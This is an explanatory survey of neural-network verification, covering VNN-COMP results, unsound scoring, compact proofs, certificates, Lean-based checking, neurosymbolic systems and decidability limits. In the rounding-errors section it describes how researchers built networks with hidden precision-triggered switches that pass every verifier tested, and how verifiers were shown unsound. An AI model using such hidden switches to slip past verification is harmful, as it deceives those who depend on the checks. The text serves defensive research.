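Researchers have compared their verification tools in the annual VNN-COMP since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each test instance consists of a network, a rule and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

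α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when the main track had grown from 16 benchmarks to 24. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. One benchmark with very small networks supplies almost a third of the instances and raises α,β-CROWN's percentage. Without that benchmark, it solved 91%.

These are its results on seven of the benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

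| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | fully connected | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
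| TinyImageNet | convolutional | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some instances took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for a network with 138 million parameters but failed on 77 instances for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The transformers had only two or three layers, and the benchmark's designers had already simplified them. Transformers multiply computed values together and apply exponentials. Unlike a ReLU, neither operation becomes linear after a split.

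The share of solved instances is also hard to interpret, because benchmark designers often select for difficulty. The ViT and CIFAR-100 benchmarks leave out images for which simple bound propagation already gives a proof. Tests that preceded another benchmark give a better idea of the typical case. In these tests, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 images for each of six networks, all specially trained to be easier to verify. The rule was that no change up to a fixed size per pixel may alter the network's answer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without either proving or disproving the rule.

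A more accurate network can have a weaker guarantee. Two of these networks classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and one is a wider version of the other. The wider network was right on 85.4% of the images, against 83.5% for the narrower one. But α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was both right and stable for only 60.3% of the images with the wider network, against 66.0% with the narrower one. It timed out on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one.

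An entry called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. It searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Splitting doesn't explain the whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

All of these networks are tiny compared with a modern language model. SafeNLP is about language, but its networks only classify sentences that a separate model has already turned into lists of 30 numbers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal verification faces severe problems of scale and specification when applied directly to large foundation models. It recommends verifying smaller components and the interfaces between them.

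### What a competition score does not establish

The organisers usually don't know whether a rule is true. If one tool reports that the rule holds and another that it fails, they ask for the counterexample and run the network on it. A tool is therefore penalised for a false "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

This lets tools score points without proving anything. SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and its developer calls its "holds" answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited 204 of these, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and penalised only two of the tool's answers.

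A more serious case is the ViT benchmark, where a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. ACT's lead on ViT may be a real advance or an error, and there is no way to tell from the contest.

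Some benchmarks address this by including rules whose status is known. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and gave one answer that the organisers rejected, which was its only penalty on the main track.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties there. People have less reason to trust its code by default than any other tool's, because its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months. A good benchmark record is some evidence that such a program is sound, but it is the same kind of evidence that testing gives for a network, with the same limits.

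### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Branch and bound treats the weights as arbitrary numbers, so someone who knows how the network works can often find a simpler proof. In Bollig's network, the last two terms always combine to x₂, so the output is the larger input and the rule follows in one line. The same proof works for inputs between −1 and 1, where all three neurons can switch and a verifier would have more cases to check.

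Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a research method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list and then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running such a network on every possible list proves its exact accuracy. But there are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers when each number can take 64 values, and each added number multiplies that count by 64. A compact proof replaces most of this computation with an argument about how the weights produce the answer.

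Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 training runs. They compared the length of each proof, measured by the computation needed to check it, with the tightness of its bound on the model's accuracy. Shortening a proof usually means ignoring some detail of the weights and assuming the worst about it, which lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee. They found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of how the model works, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

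The main obstacle is the part of the weights that no explanation covers. Bollig's second network, which has irregular weights, also computes roughly the larger input, but no simple identity accounts for its errors. A proof has to allow for the largest error, which is 0.853 when the inputs lie between 0 and 10. A deeper network has unexplained errors at every stage. These may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof that bounds each one separately has to add the bounds together. Gross and colleagues identify these compounding errors as the key challenge.

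In a follow-up, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on multiplication in finite groups, a generalisation of ordinary arithmetic. Their explanation of the mechanism led to useful accuracy bounds for a large fraction of the networks, while explanations from earlier work led to none. Researchers can thus use a compact proof to test whether an explanation is good. The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs, which is weaker than proving that a rule holds for each one.

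### Rounding errors and the deployed network

The calculations so far used exact numbers, but computers round. In single precision, the format many networks run in, a number has about seven significant digits. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations can also matter. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

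Rounding errors can cause the verifier itself to give wrong results. Szász and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploited numerical weaknesses in a mixed-integer solver. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound. Their attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

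VNN-COMP had a milder version of the problem. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a rule while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output in one fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output misses the required condition by up to 0.0001 still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Borderline results may still differ on another machine.

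Szász and colleagues argue that better arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the deeper problem. Verifiers analyse a function on real numbers, whereas the deployed network performs rounded operations, often in an order that varies between runs. A verifier that is sound for the function can therefore be wrong about the deployed network.

An attacker can exploit the difference. A sum like those above is 0 on one system and 1 on another, so a network can use it as a switch. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well under exact mathematics but misbehave when they detect a particular precision or order of operations. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

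How much rounding matters depends on who made the network. If nobody has tampered with it, rounding will usually change the outputs very little, and the rule will still hold if the proof leaves enough margin. In the worked example, the output never exceeds 1 and the rule allows anything below 1.2, which leaves a margin of 0.2. A margin doesn't protect against a hidden switch, which can change the output by any amount, so a buyer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier needs more than a proof that ignores rounding.

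One remedy is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) evaluates eight general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. Without added models of library functions, ESBMC solved the most tasks of any tool that made no mistakes, but only 162. CBMC solved 371 but reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous error of declaring ten false properties true.

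Another option is to restrict how the network is deployed. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic bounds the deployed network's result if the verifier knows which orders of addition give the extreme values. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. Both approaches require control over the hardware and software that run the network.

### Certificates

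The verifier itself can contain errors. Desmartin and colleagues note that a mature verifier is so large that proving its code correct would be close to infeasible. A more practical remedy is for the verifier to output a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

A counterexample needs no separate certificate, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. Showing that no counterexample exists is harder. Marabou does this with the Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about linear constraints. According to the lemma, either the constraints have a solution or some weighted sum of them produces an obvious contradiction. In the second case, the weights serve as a certificate that no solution exists.

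The worked example has a small one. In the case z ≤ 0, where f = 0, the constraints on a counterexample include

y − 1.2 ≥ 0
1 − x₂ ≥ 0
−f ≥ 0
f + x₂ − y = 0

Adding up the left-hand sides cancels every variable and leaves −0.2. The right-hand sides require the total to be at least 0, so no solution exists. In the case z ≥ 0, where f = x₁ − x₂, the same thing happens with

y − 1.2 ≥ 0
1 − x₁ ≥ 0
f + x₂ − y = 0
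x₁ − x₂ − f = 0

These also add up to −0.2. The full certificate consists of the split on the first neuron and two lists of weights, all equal to 1. A checker must confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. It doesn't need the simplex algorithm or a strategy for choosing splits.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check such a list of weights is proportional to the size of the constraints and the certificate. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction among constraints on d variables never needs more than d + 1 of them. The first case above has three variables and uses four constraints, which is the maximum. The number of cases has no such limit, so a hard query can still produce an enormous certificate.

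Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that had not been proved correct. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them, and presented the new checker at a theorem-proving conference in 2025. They proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. It uses exact arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot affect its result.

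Desmartin and colleagues tested their Imandra checker on 456 queries about two small networks, a collision predictor with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. It accepted every certificate. Marabou took between 5 and 6 seconds per query on average, the C++ checker at most a few hundredths of a second, and the Imandra checker about 25 to 27 seconds. So checking a proof with full assurance took nearly five times as long as finding it. The tests left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more. They also ran with some of Marabou's optimisations switched off, because its certificates don't yet cover them in the same form.

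VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal, so the 2026 contest awarded points for proofs without requiring an independent check. Even an exact certificate would not resolve the objection from Szász and colleagues, because the certificate would apply to the network as a function on real numbers.

### Networks inside Lean

*TorchLean* tries to narrow both gaps by defining the network itself in Lean. Training, execution and verification all use this one definition, and Lean theorems state what each operation means. External verifiers may supply bounds, but these are accepted only after a checker in Lean has recomputed or confirmed them.

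So far, the Lean versions of these methods prove much less than an external program does. On 30 instances with a network for handwritten digits, Lean's interval propagation proved none and its CROWN proved six, with or without adjustable slopes. An external α-CROWN program proved 13, but nobody had replayed its results in Lean.

Even the six checked results depend on more than Lean's small trusted core. For speed, that test used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, whose behavior the core cannot verify. TorchLean also has its own bit-by-bit definition of single-precision arithmetic, which allows theorems about rounding. But in one experiment with a neural controller, a step that took about 0.015 seconds in Python took about 1,212 seconds with this definition, roughly 80,000 times as long. The proofs do not cover the code for graphics processors, and TorchLean records as an assumption that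 this code agrees with the Lean definitions.

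## Can a hybrid of network and logic be verified as a whole?

A network verifier normally checks only the network's outputs. In a hybrid system, a reasoning layer uses those outputs to compute the answer people care about. In one common design, a network outputs a probability for each concept, and rules turn those probabilities into a probability for the answer. Researchers can cover both parts of this design in a single proof, but so far only for small networks and tiny changes to the input.

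### From concept probabilities to an answer

Manginas and colleagues apply their two driving rules (brake for a red light or a car in front, and accelerate exactly when not braking) to an image for which the networks output these probabilities:

red light 0.6, car in front 0.8, brake 0.7, accelerate 0.3.

To find the probability that the rules hold, the reasoning layer uses weighted model counting. Each way of making the four statements true or false is a "world", and logicians call a world that satisfies the rules a model of them. The method gives every world a weight and adds up the weights of the models. In the definition that Manginas and colleagues use, a world's weight is the product of p(v) for every true statement v and 1 − p(v) for every false one:

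WMC(φ) = Σ (over worlds that satisfy φ) ∏ (v true) p(v) × ∏ (v false) (1 − p(v)).

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given image, the statements are independent. This table gives the weights of the five worlds that satisfy the driving rules, first under that definition and then under a second reading in which braking and accelerating are two outcomes of one choice:

| World | Four separate statements | One choice of action |
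|---|---|---|
| Brake, red light, car in front | 0.2352 | 0.336 |
| Brake, red light, no car | 0.0588 | 0.084 |
| Brake, no red light, car in front | 0.1568 | 0.224 |
| Brake, no red light, no car | 0.0392 | 0.056 |
| Accelerate, no red light, no car | 0.0072 | 0.024 |
| Total | 0.4972 | 0.724 |

With four separate statements, the car might take both actions at once (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) or neither (also 0.21). Both cases break the second rule, so 42% of the probability goes to situations that cannot arise. But the network that selects the action ends in a softmax, a function that makes its outputs add up to 1, so 0.7 and 0.3 describe a single choice and the second rule always holds. The car can then break the rules only by accelerating when there is a red light or a car in front. This has probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.276, so the car obeys the rules with probability 1 − 0.276 = 0.724.

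The definition in Manginas and colleagues gives the first reading, but their worked example uses the second. A broader definition in *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) covers both, because it assigns a weight to each statement and a separate weight to its negation. If "not braking" and "not accelerating" both get weight 1, the count is 0.724. The choice of reading decides the outcome, because Manginas and colleagues require a probability above 0.5, which 0.724 meets and 0.497 does not.

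### Compiling the rules into a circuit

A rule with n statements has 2ⁿ worlds, and weighted model counting is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary propositional formula, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Knowledge compilation does the slow computation once, before the system processes any images. A compiler rewrites the formula as a graph of "and" and "or" operations in which the branches of an "or" can never be true together and the parts of an "and" share no statements. Probabilities can then be added at every "or" and multiplied at every "and", while a negated statement gets 1 minus its probability.

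The driving rules compile to "brake, or else accelerate with no red light and no car in front". The corresponding circuit is

p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)
= 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

The circuit replaces the sum over five worlds, and the system can reuse it for every image.

Compilation can fail when the formula grows too large. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids writing the formula out. It fixes one network output at a time and uses a helper procedure to check whether the answer is already settled. Suppose the system reads two two-digit numbers from images and needs the probability that they add up to 63. If the algorithm fixes the last digits as 2 and 5, the sum must end in 7, so it can drop all 100 combinations of first digits. An approximate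 version stops earlier and still guarantees a limit on its error, which Valentin and colleagues say previous approximations did not. These guarantees cover the calculation for one input, but a verifier needs a range that holds for a whole set of inputs.

### Why exact bounds are hard

Suppose a verifier has analysed the networks and found that, for every image in some set, the outputs stay within these ranges:

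red light 0.5–0.7, car in front 0.7–0.9, brake 0.6–0.8, accelerate 0.2–0.4.

Together the four ranges form a four-dimensional box. If three of the outputs stay fixed, the circuit's result is a straight-line function of the fourth, so its lowest and highest values lie at the ends of that output's range. Applying this to each output in turn shows that the lowest and highest values over the whole box lie at corners. A box for n outputs has 2ⁿ corners, so this one has sixteen.

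In this example the worst corner is obvious. The result falls when a red light or a car in front becomes more likely and rises with the other two outputs, so its minimum is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606. With more complicated rules, the same concept can raise one part of the circuit and lower another, so nobody can pick the worst corner by inspection.

This can get hard when, for example, some concepts range from 0 to 1 and all the others are fixed at 0.5. Each corner then makes every concept in the first group true or false, and the weighted count at that corner is the share of the second group's settings that satisfy the rule. The upper bound exceeds 0.5 exactly when some choice for the first group satisfies the rule in more than half of the second group's settings. Checking this requires a search over choices for the first group, with a count over the second group's settings at every step.

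Complexity theorists write NP^#P for problems of this kind, where NP stands for the search and #P for the counting. Manginas and colleagues show that computing exact bounds is NP^#P-hard for a solver that starts from the uncompiled formula. The conference version of their work, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), proves that a yes-or-no version of the core problem is complete for the closely related class NP^PP, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. After compilation, the counting takes little computation, but the solver still has to search over the corners for every image.

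### Running one proof through both parts

Manginas and colleagues avoid the search by treating the circuit as extra layers of the network. The circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, which network verifiers already handle. They build the networks and the circuit as one module, export it in ONNX, the standard file format for neural networks, and give the file to the verifier auto_LiRPA. Bound propagation then runs from the pixels, through the concepts, to the final probability.

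As usual with intervals, the bound is looser than it could be. In the box above, the worst corner combines brake 0.6 with accelerate 0.2, although the two must add up to 1. The lowest value that can actually occur is 0.612, so the bound is only slightly loose.

It can be much larger when the same output appears several times in a circuit. Suppose two separate detectors report accelerate between 0.6 and 0.8 and brake between 0.2 and 0.4, and the rule is that exactly one of them is true. The circuit is

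a × (1 − b) + b × (1 − a).

The rule's probability ranges from 0.52 to 0.68 at the corners of the box, so it always exceeds 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives 0.36 to 0.64 for the first product and 0.04 to 0.16 for the second, so it gives 0.40 to 0.80 for the sum. The proof fails because the lower bound of 0.40 combines the first product's minimum, at b = 0.4, with the second's, at b = 0.2, and b cannot have both values at once.

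*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) reports the same weakness in programs with unknown probabilities. In its example, one outcome scores 10 and another −10, and the two are linked so that the expected score is exactly 0. A single pass with intervals gives −5 to 5, which is sound but far too wide. Intervals can also track rounding errors in the count. In tests reported in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025), they never overstated how many digits were correct.

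### Adding handwritten digits

Manginas and colleagues first tested their method on sums of handwritten digits. A small network reads each digit with 98% accuracy, and the rules of addition are used to calculate a probability for every possible sum. The circuit grows as digits are added because more combinations can produce the same sum. Two digits can add up to 17 in two ways, while five digits can do so in 4,335.

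The comparison covers two methods, both of which use intervals for the network. One then solves the circuit exactly with an optimiser, and the other uses intervals for the circuit too. An instance counts as robust if the system provably gives the right sum for every change of up to 0.001 per pixel.

| Digits | Robust, exact through the rules | Robust, intervals throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
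| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

Using intervals lowers the figure by almost nothing for sums of up to four digits and by 1.64 percentage points for sums of five. Part of the decline in both columns is unrelated to robustness, because the network misreads some digits even in unperturbed images. At 98% accuracy per digit, it reads every digit correctly in about 96% of sums of two digits and 90% of sums of five.

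The exact method ran out of time first. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, it verified no five-digit sums within 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the interval method used one. With six digits and changes of 0.001, it finished fewer than 5% of the sums.

Neither column shows how many sums are robust, because even the "exact" method starts from interval bounds on the network. A verifier that is exact throughout could determine this number, but Marabou could not run on the whole system because it did not support operations such as softmax. On the digit network alone, it took an average of 314 seconds per image over 100 images.

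### Driving scenes

The second experiment uses ROAD-R, a collection of 22 dashcam videos with labels for road users and their actions. Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds and kept the 3,143 whose labels obey the driving rules. They trained two six-layer networks on 80% of these frames. On the remaining frames, the network that detects red lights and cars in front is 97.2% accurate, and the one that chooses between stopping and moving forward is 96.3% accurate. A frame counts as robust if the probability that the rules hold provably stays above 0.5 for every possible change of up to a given amount in each pixel.

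Manginas and colleagues do not state how they scaled the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The last column uses that scale.

| Largest change per pixel | Frames proved robust | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 1/390 |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 1/80 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 1/40 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 1/8 |
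| 0.001 | 0.00% | 1/4 |

Other common scalings, such as −1 to 1 or 0 to 255, make a grey level larger, so the changes would be smaller by comparison. The largest change in the table is therefore at most about a quarter of one grey level, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A set of that size contains no other 8-bit image, although shrinking a bigger frame can blend pixels and produce finer steps. Fog, glare or a dirty lens changes pixels by far more.

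The zero in the last row means only that the verifier proved nothing at that distance, and the true share of robust frames could be much higher. Verifying each frame took only 0.09 seconds, so there is plenty of time to compute tighter bounds. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter forms of bound propagation, and also training that makes networks easier to verify, which they expect to increase the provable distance substantially.

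### What a probability above 0.5 guarantees

A successful proof shows that the probability the system assigns to the rules being followed stays above 0.5 for inputs near one tested frame. This is weaker than showing that the car always follows them. In the worked example, the probability is 0.724, which passes but leaves a 0.276 probability that the car accelerates when it should brake.

The proof does not even guarantee that the system's most likely outputs satisfy the rules. Suppose the networks output accelerate 0.6, red light 0.6 and car in front 0. The most likely reading is that the light is red and the car accelerates, which is a violation. But the probability that the rules hold is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the frame passes. A threshold of 0.75 would rule out such cases. If accelerating and at least one hazard both have probabilities above 0.5, the probability of a violation is above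 0.25, so the probability that the rules hold is below 0.75.

In this experiment the circuit only measures how well the action network agrees with the hazard detector, and the rules do not control the car. The detector plays the same role as the second network that Xie and colleagues used to define a stop sign, so a proof again depends on how good the detector is.

### How far concept errors can spread

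A hybrid system could turn a small error in a concept into a large error in the answer. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study image classifiers in which a network recognises attributes, such as colour and shape, and a circuit learned from data derives the class from them. They prove that the change in the answer is at most the sum of the changes in the attributes, provided that the attributes are independent for a given image. They measure change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

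The hybrid's answer is a weighted average. The circuit gives a fixed class probability for each combination of attributes, and an attacker who alters the image changes only the weights. The class distributions before and after the attack are therefore no further apart than the two sets of weights.

The same argument applies to the driving circuit. If the red light, the car in front and the choice of action can each shift by 0.1, the result shifts by at most 0.3, from 0.724 to no lower than 0.424. The interval calculation gave a lower bound of 0.606 for the same ranges, so the general theorem is too weak here to prove what the interval calculation proves. But the theorem holds for any circuit, however large.

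Chen and Zhao conclude that robustness depends only on the attribute network. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the change, and the circuit still affects how close the change comes to that limit. For example, a circuit that ignored the attributes would be perfectly robust.

Chen and Zhao also show that the way attributes are combined can help resist attacks. A no-entry sign is red, circular and has a slash. If an attacker makes the network output "blue" instead of "red", the combination of blue, circle and slash matches no familiar sign and contributes little to "no entry". Their revised method counts such a combination towards the nearest class. When any two classes differ in at least three attributes, the method can correct one wrong attribute, as an error-correcting code corrects a wrong digit. They prove that this improves the guaranteed limit under certain conditions, one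 of which is that the network's outputs are deliberately randomised. In their tests, the method also withstood three kinds of attack better than earlier concept-based classifiers, though it may lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

### Agents that act over time

The systems described so far give one answer per image, whereas a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its network's next input. Verification of such hybrid agents began earlier, with rules that involve no probabilities. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that perceive through a neural network and choose actions by ordinary programmed logic. The logic lists the actions allowed in each state, and the agent may pick any of them.

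Their specifications state what a group of agents can achieve. A typical one is "this pilot has a strategy that puts the two aircraft at a safe distance after k steps, whatever the other pilot does". The number of steps has to be fixed in advance because the problem is otherwise undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case.

The verifier turns the question into a mixed-integer program. It encodes the perception network's constraints once for each possible next state and searches for a starting state that breaks the specification. A binary variable selects the action when the specification requires some action to exist, and the program includes all the resulting states together when the specification covers every action. Akintunde and colleagues prove this translation sound and complete, although their tool solves the programs in floating-point arithmetic with a small tolerance.

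The test case has two aircraft, each with a neural collision-avoidance system. Each system uses nine networks with seven layers of 45 neurons. Every second, one of these networks takes four numbers about the encounter as input and outputs advice, such as a change in climb rate. Each pilot then has two possible accelerations, which gives four combinations per second and 1,024 sequences over five seconds.

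The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, at one of four relative heights. Checks one second ahead took less than a second. For two of the starting heights, the tool completed every check up to five seconds ahead in under ten seconds. For the other two, no version of the tool completed a check four seconds ahead within the one-hour limit.

Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extended this approach to groups of any size. If all agents are copies of one template, a question about any number of agents reduces to a question about a limited number, which the earlier method can answer. They tested the extension on a game in which agents decide whether to guard a shared resource.

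These agents treat the network's perceptions as certain, so the verifier cannot use the network's uncertainty. Gutierrez (2026) combines strategic reasoning with probabilities in a game-theoretic model of several hybrid agents. In single-round games, calculating how good an outcome is for an agent amounts to weighted model counting, so the counting problem from the driving example arises again for every combination of strategies the agents might choose.

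## Which reasoning systems are too hard to verify?

Network verifiers run out of time on some instances, and computing exact bounds for hybrid systems requires a search that nobody knows how to avoid. Better programs may fix some of these failures. But for some kinds of model, mathematicians have proved that no program can check every rule, however long it runs. Whether such a proof applies to a kind of model can depend on details that look minor, such as how many digits the model keeps in each number.

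### One question behind many rules

Most of these results concern the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given model produce a specified output. Researchers call this problem reachability when the model is an ordinary network, and satisfiability or non-emptiness when the model accepts or rejects a text.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) show how to test a rule by checking whether a model accepts any text at all. Their example is a model that should accept a text only if a value immediately follows every key. Suppose the model screens prescriptions, the key is the word "dose" and the values are numbers. The model breaks the rule if it accepts a text in which an occurrence of "dose" has no number immediately after it. To search for such a text, a verifier can add a small format check to the model, so that the enlarged model accepts exactly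 the texts that the original accepts and that break the format. The rule holds if the enlarged model accepts nothing.

The reverse direction proves hardness. "This model never accepts anything" is one of the simplest rules. If no program can check it for every model in a class, then no program can check all the richer rules for that class.

### ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, the question is decidable, meaning that some program always answers it correctly, but it is also NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is still an open question, known as the P versus NP problem.

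The natural way to prove a "yes" answer is to give the input itself, but an input made of real numbers might take infinitely many digits to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) bounds the number of digits needed, a step that an earlier argument had left out.

To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, Bollig turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", some with negated variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, that clause becomes

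1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

A clause's value is 0 if all three of its inputs are 0, and 1 for every other combination of zeros and ones. A negated variable enters as 1 − x instead of x. The network adds these values, so with k clauses its output is k exactly when all the clauses are true.

The inputs could still be fractions. For each variable, the network therefore has a further output,

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5,

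which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The clauses have a solution exactly if some input produces k on the main output and zero on all the others. A fast verifier would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that verification stays hard even for networks with a single layer. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that small random changes to the weights do not remove the difficulty, so hard cases do not require finely tuned weights that training would rarely produce.

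Networks with few inputs are somewhat easier to verify. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most about nʰᵈ linear pieces, which a verifier could check one by one. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One layer can divide the input space into at most 2.4 million pieces, so six layers give at most about 2 × 10³⁸. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations of 300 neurons, but still far too many to list.

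Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that any method keeping d out of the exponent would also speed up the search for cliques, which are groups of points in a graph that are all connected to one another. Nobody has found a method that fast for cliques, and most experts think none exists.

Bollig shows that verifying ReLU networks remains decidable even for rules that mix "every" and "some" freely. If the networks may also use sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU, verification becomes equivalent to a problem that Alfred Tarski posed about arithmetic with the exponential function, and nobody knows whether that problem is decidable.

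### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a road map or a web of linked facts. In each layer, every node updates its numbers using the sum of its neighbours' numbers. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proved that verification is possible for one use of these networks but impossible for another.

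Verifying a graph neural network is possible if it labels a single node and each node has a limited number of neighbours. With three layers and at most four neighbours per node, only nodes within three steps of the labelled node can affect its label, and there are at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 = 53 of them, including the node itself. There is then a finite number of graph shapes to check, each with ordinary numerical constraints.

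No program can answer the question for every network that classifies whole graphs, if the graphs may be of any size and have sufficiently rich labels. The proof uses a puzzle about dominoes with letters on both halves. Emil Post showed in 1946 that no general method exists for this puzzle. A large enough graph can encode a proposed solution of any length. The network checks the solution piece by piece at the nodes, and its final sum over all nodes shows whether any check failed. Sälzer and Lange leave some cases between these two open.

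### Transformers and tiles

A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, reads a sequence of symbols. In each layer, every position scores the other positions and receives a weighted average of their contents, a step called attention. The usual weighting, softmax, gives every position some weight. An idealised version, hardmax, divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

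Sälzer and colleagues studied transformers that read a whole text and then accept or reject it. They proved that the question is undecidable for an idealised class with exact numbers, hardmax attention and a position code that gives the network both i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i for each position i.

The proof turns tiling puzzles into transformers. A puzzle consists of a set of tile types, rules for which types may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. The goal is to fill a staircase whose rows contain one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on, for any number of rows. Such a puzzle can represent a run of a computer program. Each row records the program's memory at one moment, and the rules for vertical neighbours allow only correct steps. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for all programs.

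Sälzer and colleagues write the staircase as a single line of text, row after row. Counting from 0, row 0 is at position 0, row 1 at positions 1–2, row 2 at positions 3–5 and row 3 at positions 6–9. Row r starts at position 0 + 1 + … + r, which is why the position code includes that sum. Two layers use it to compute the row and column of every tile.

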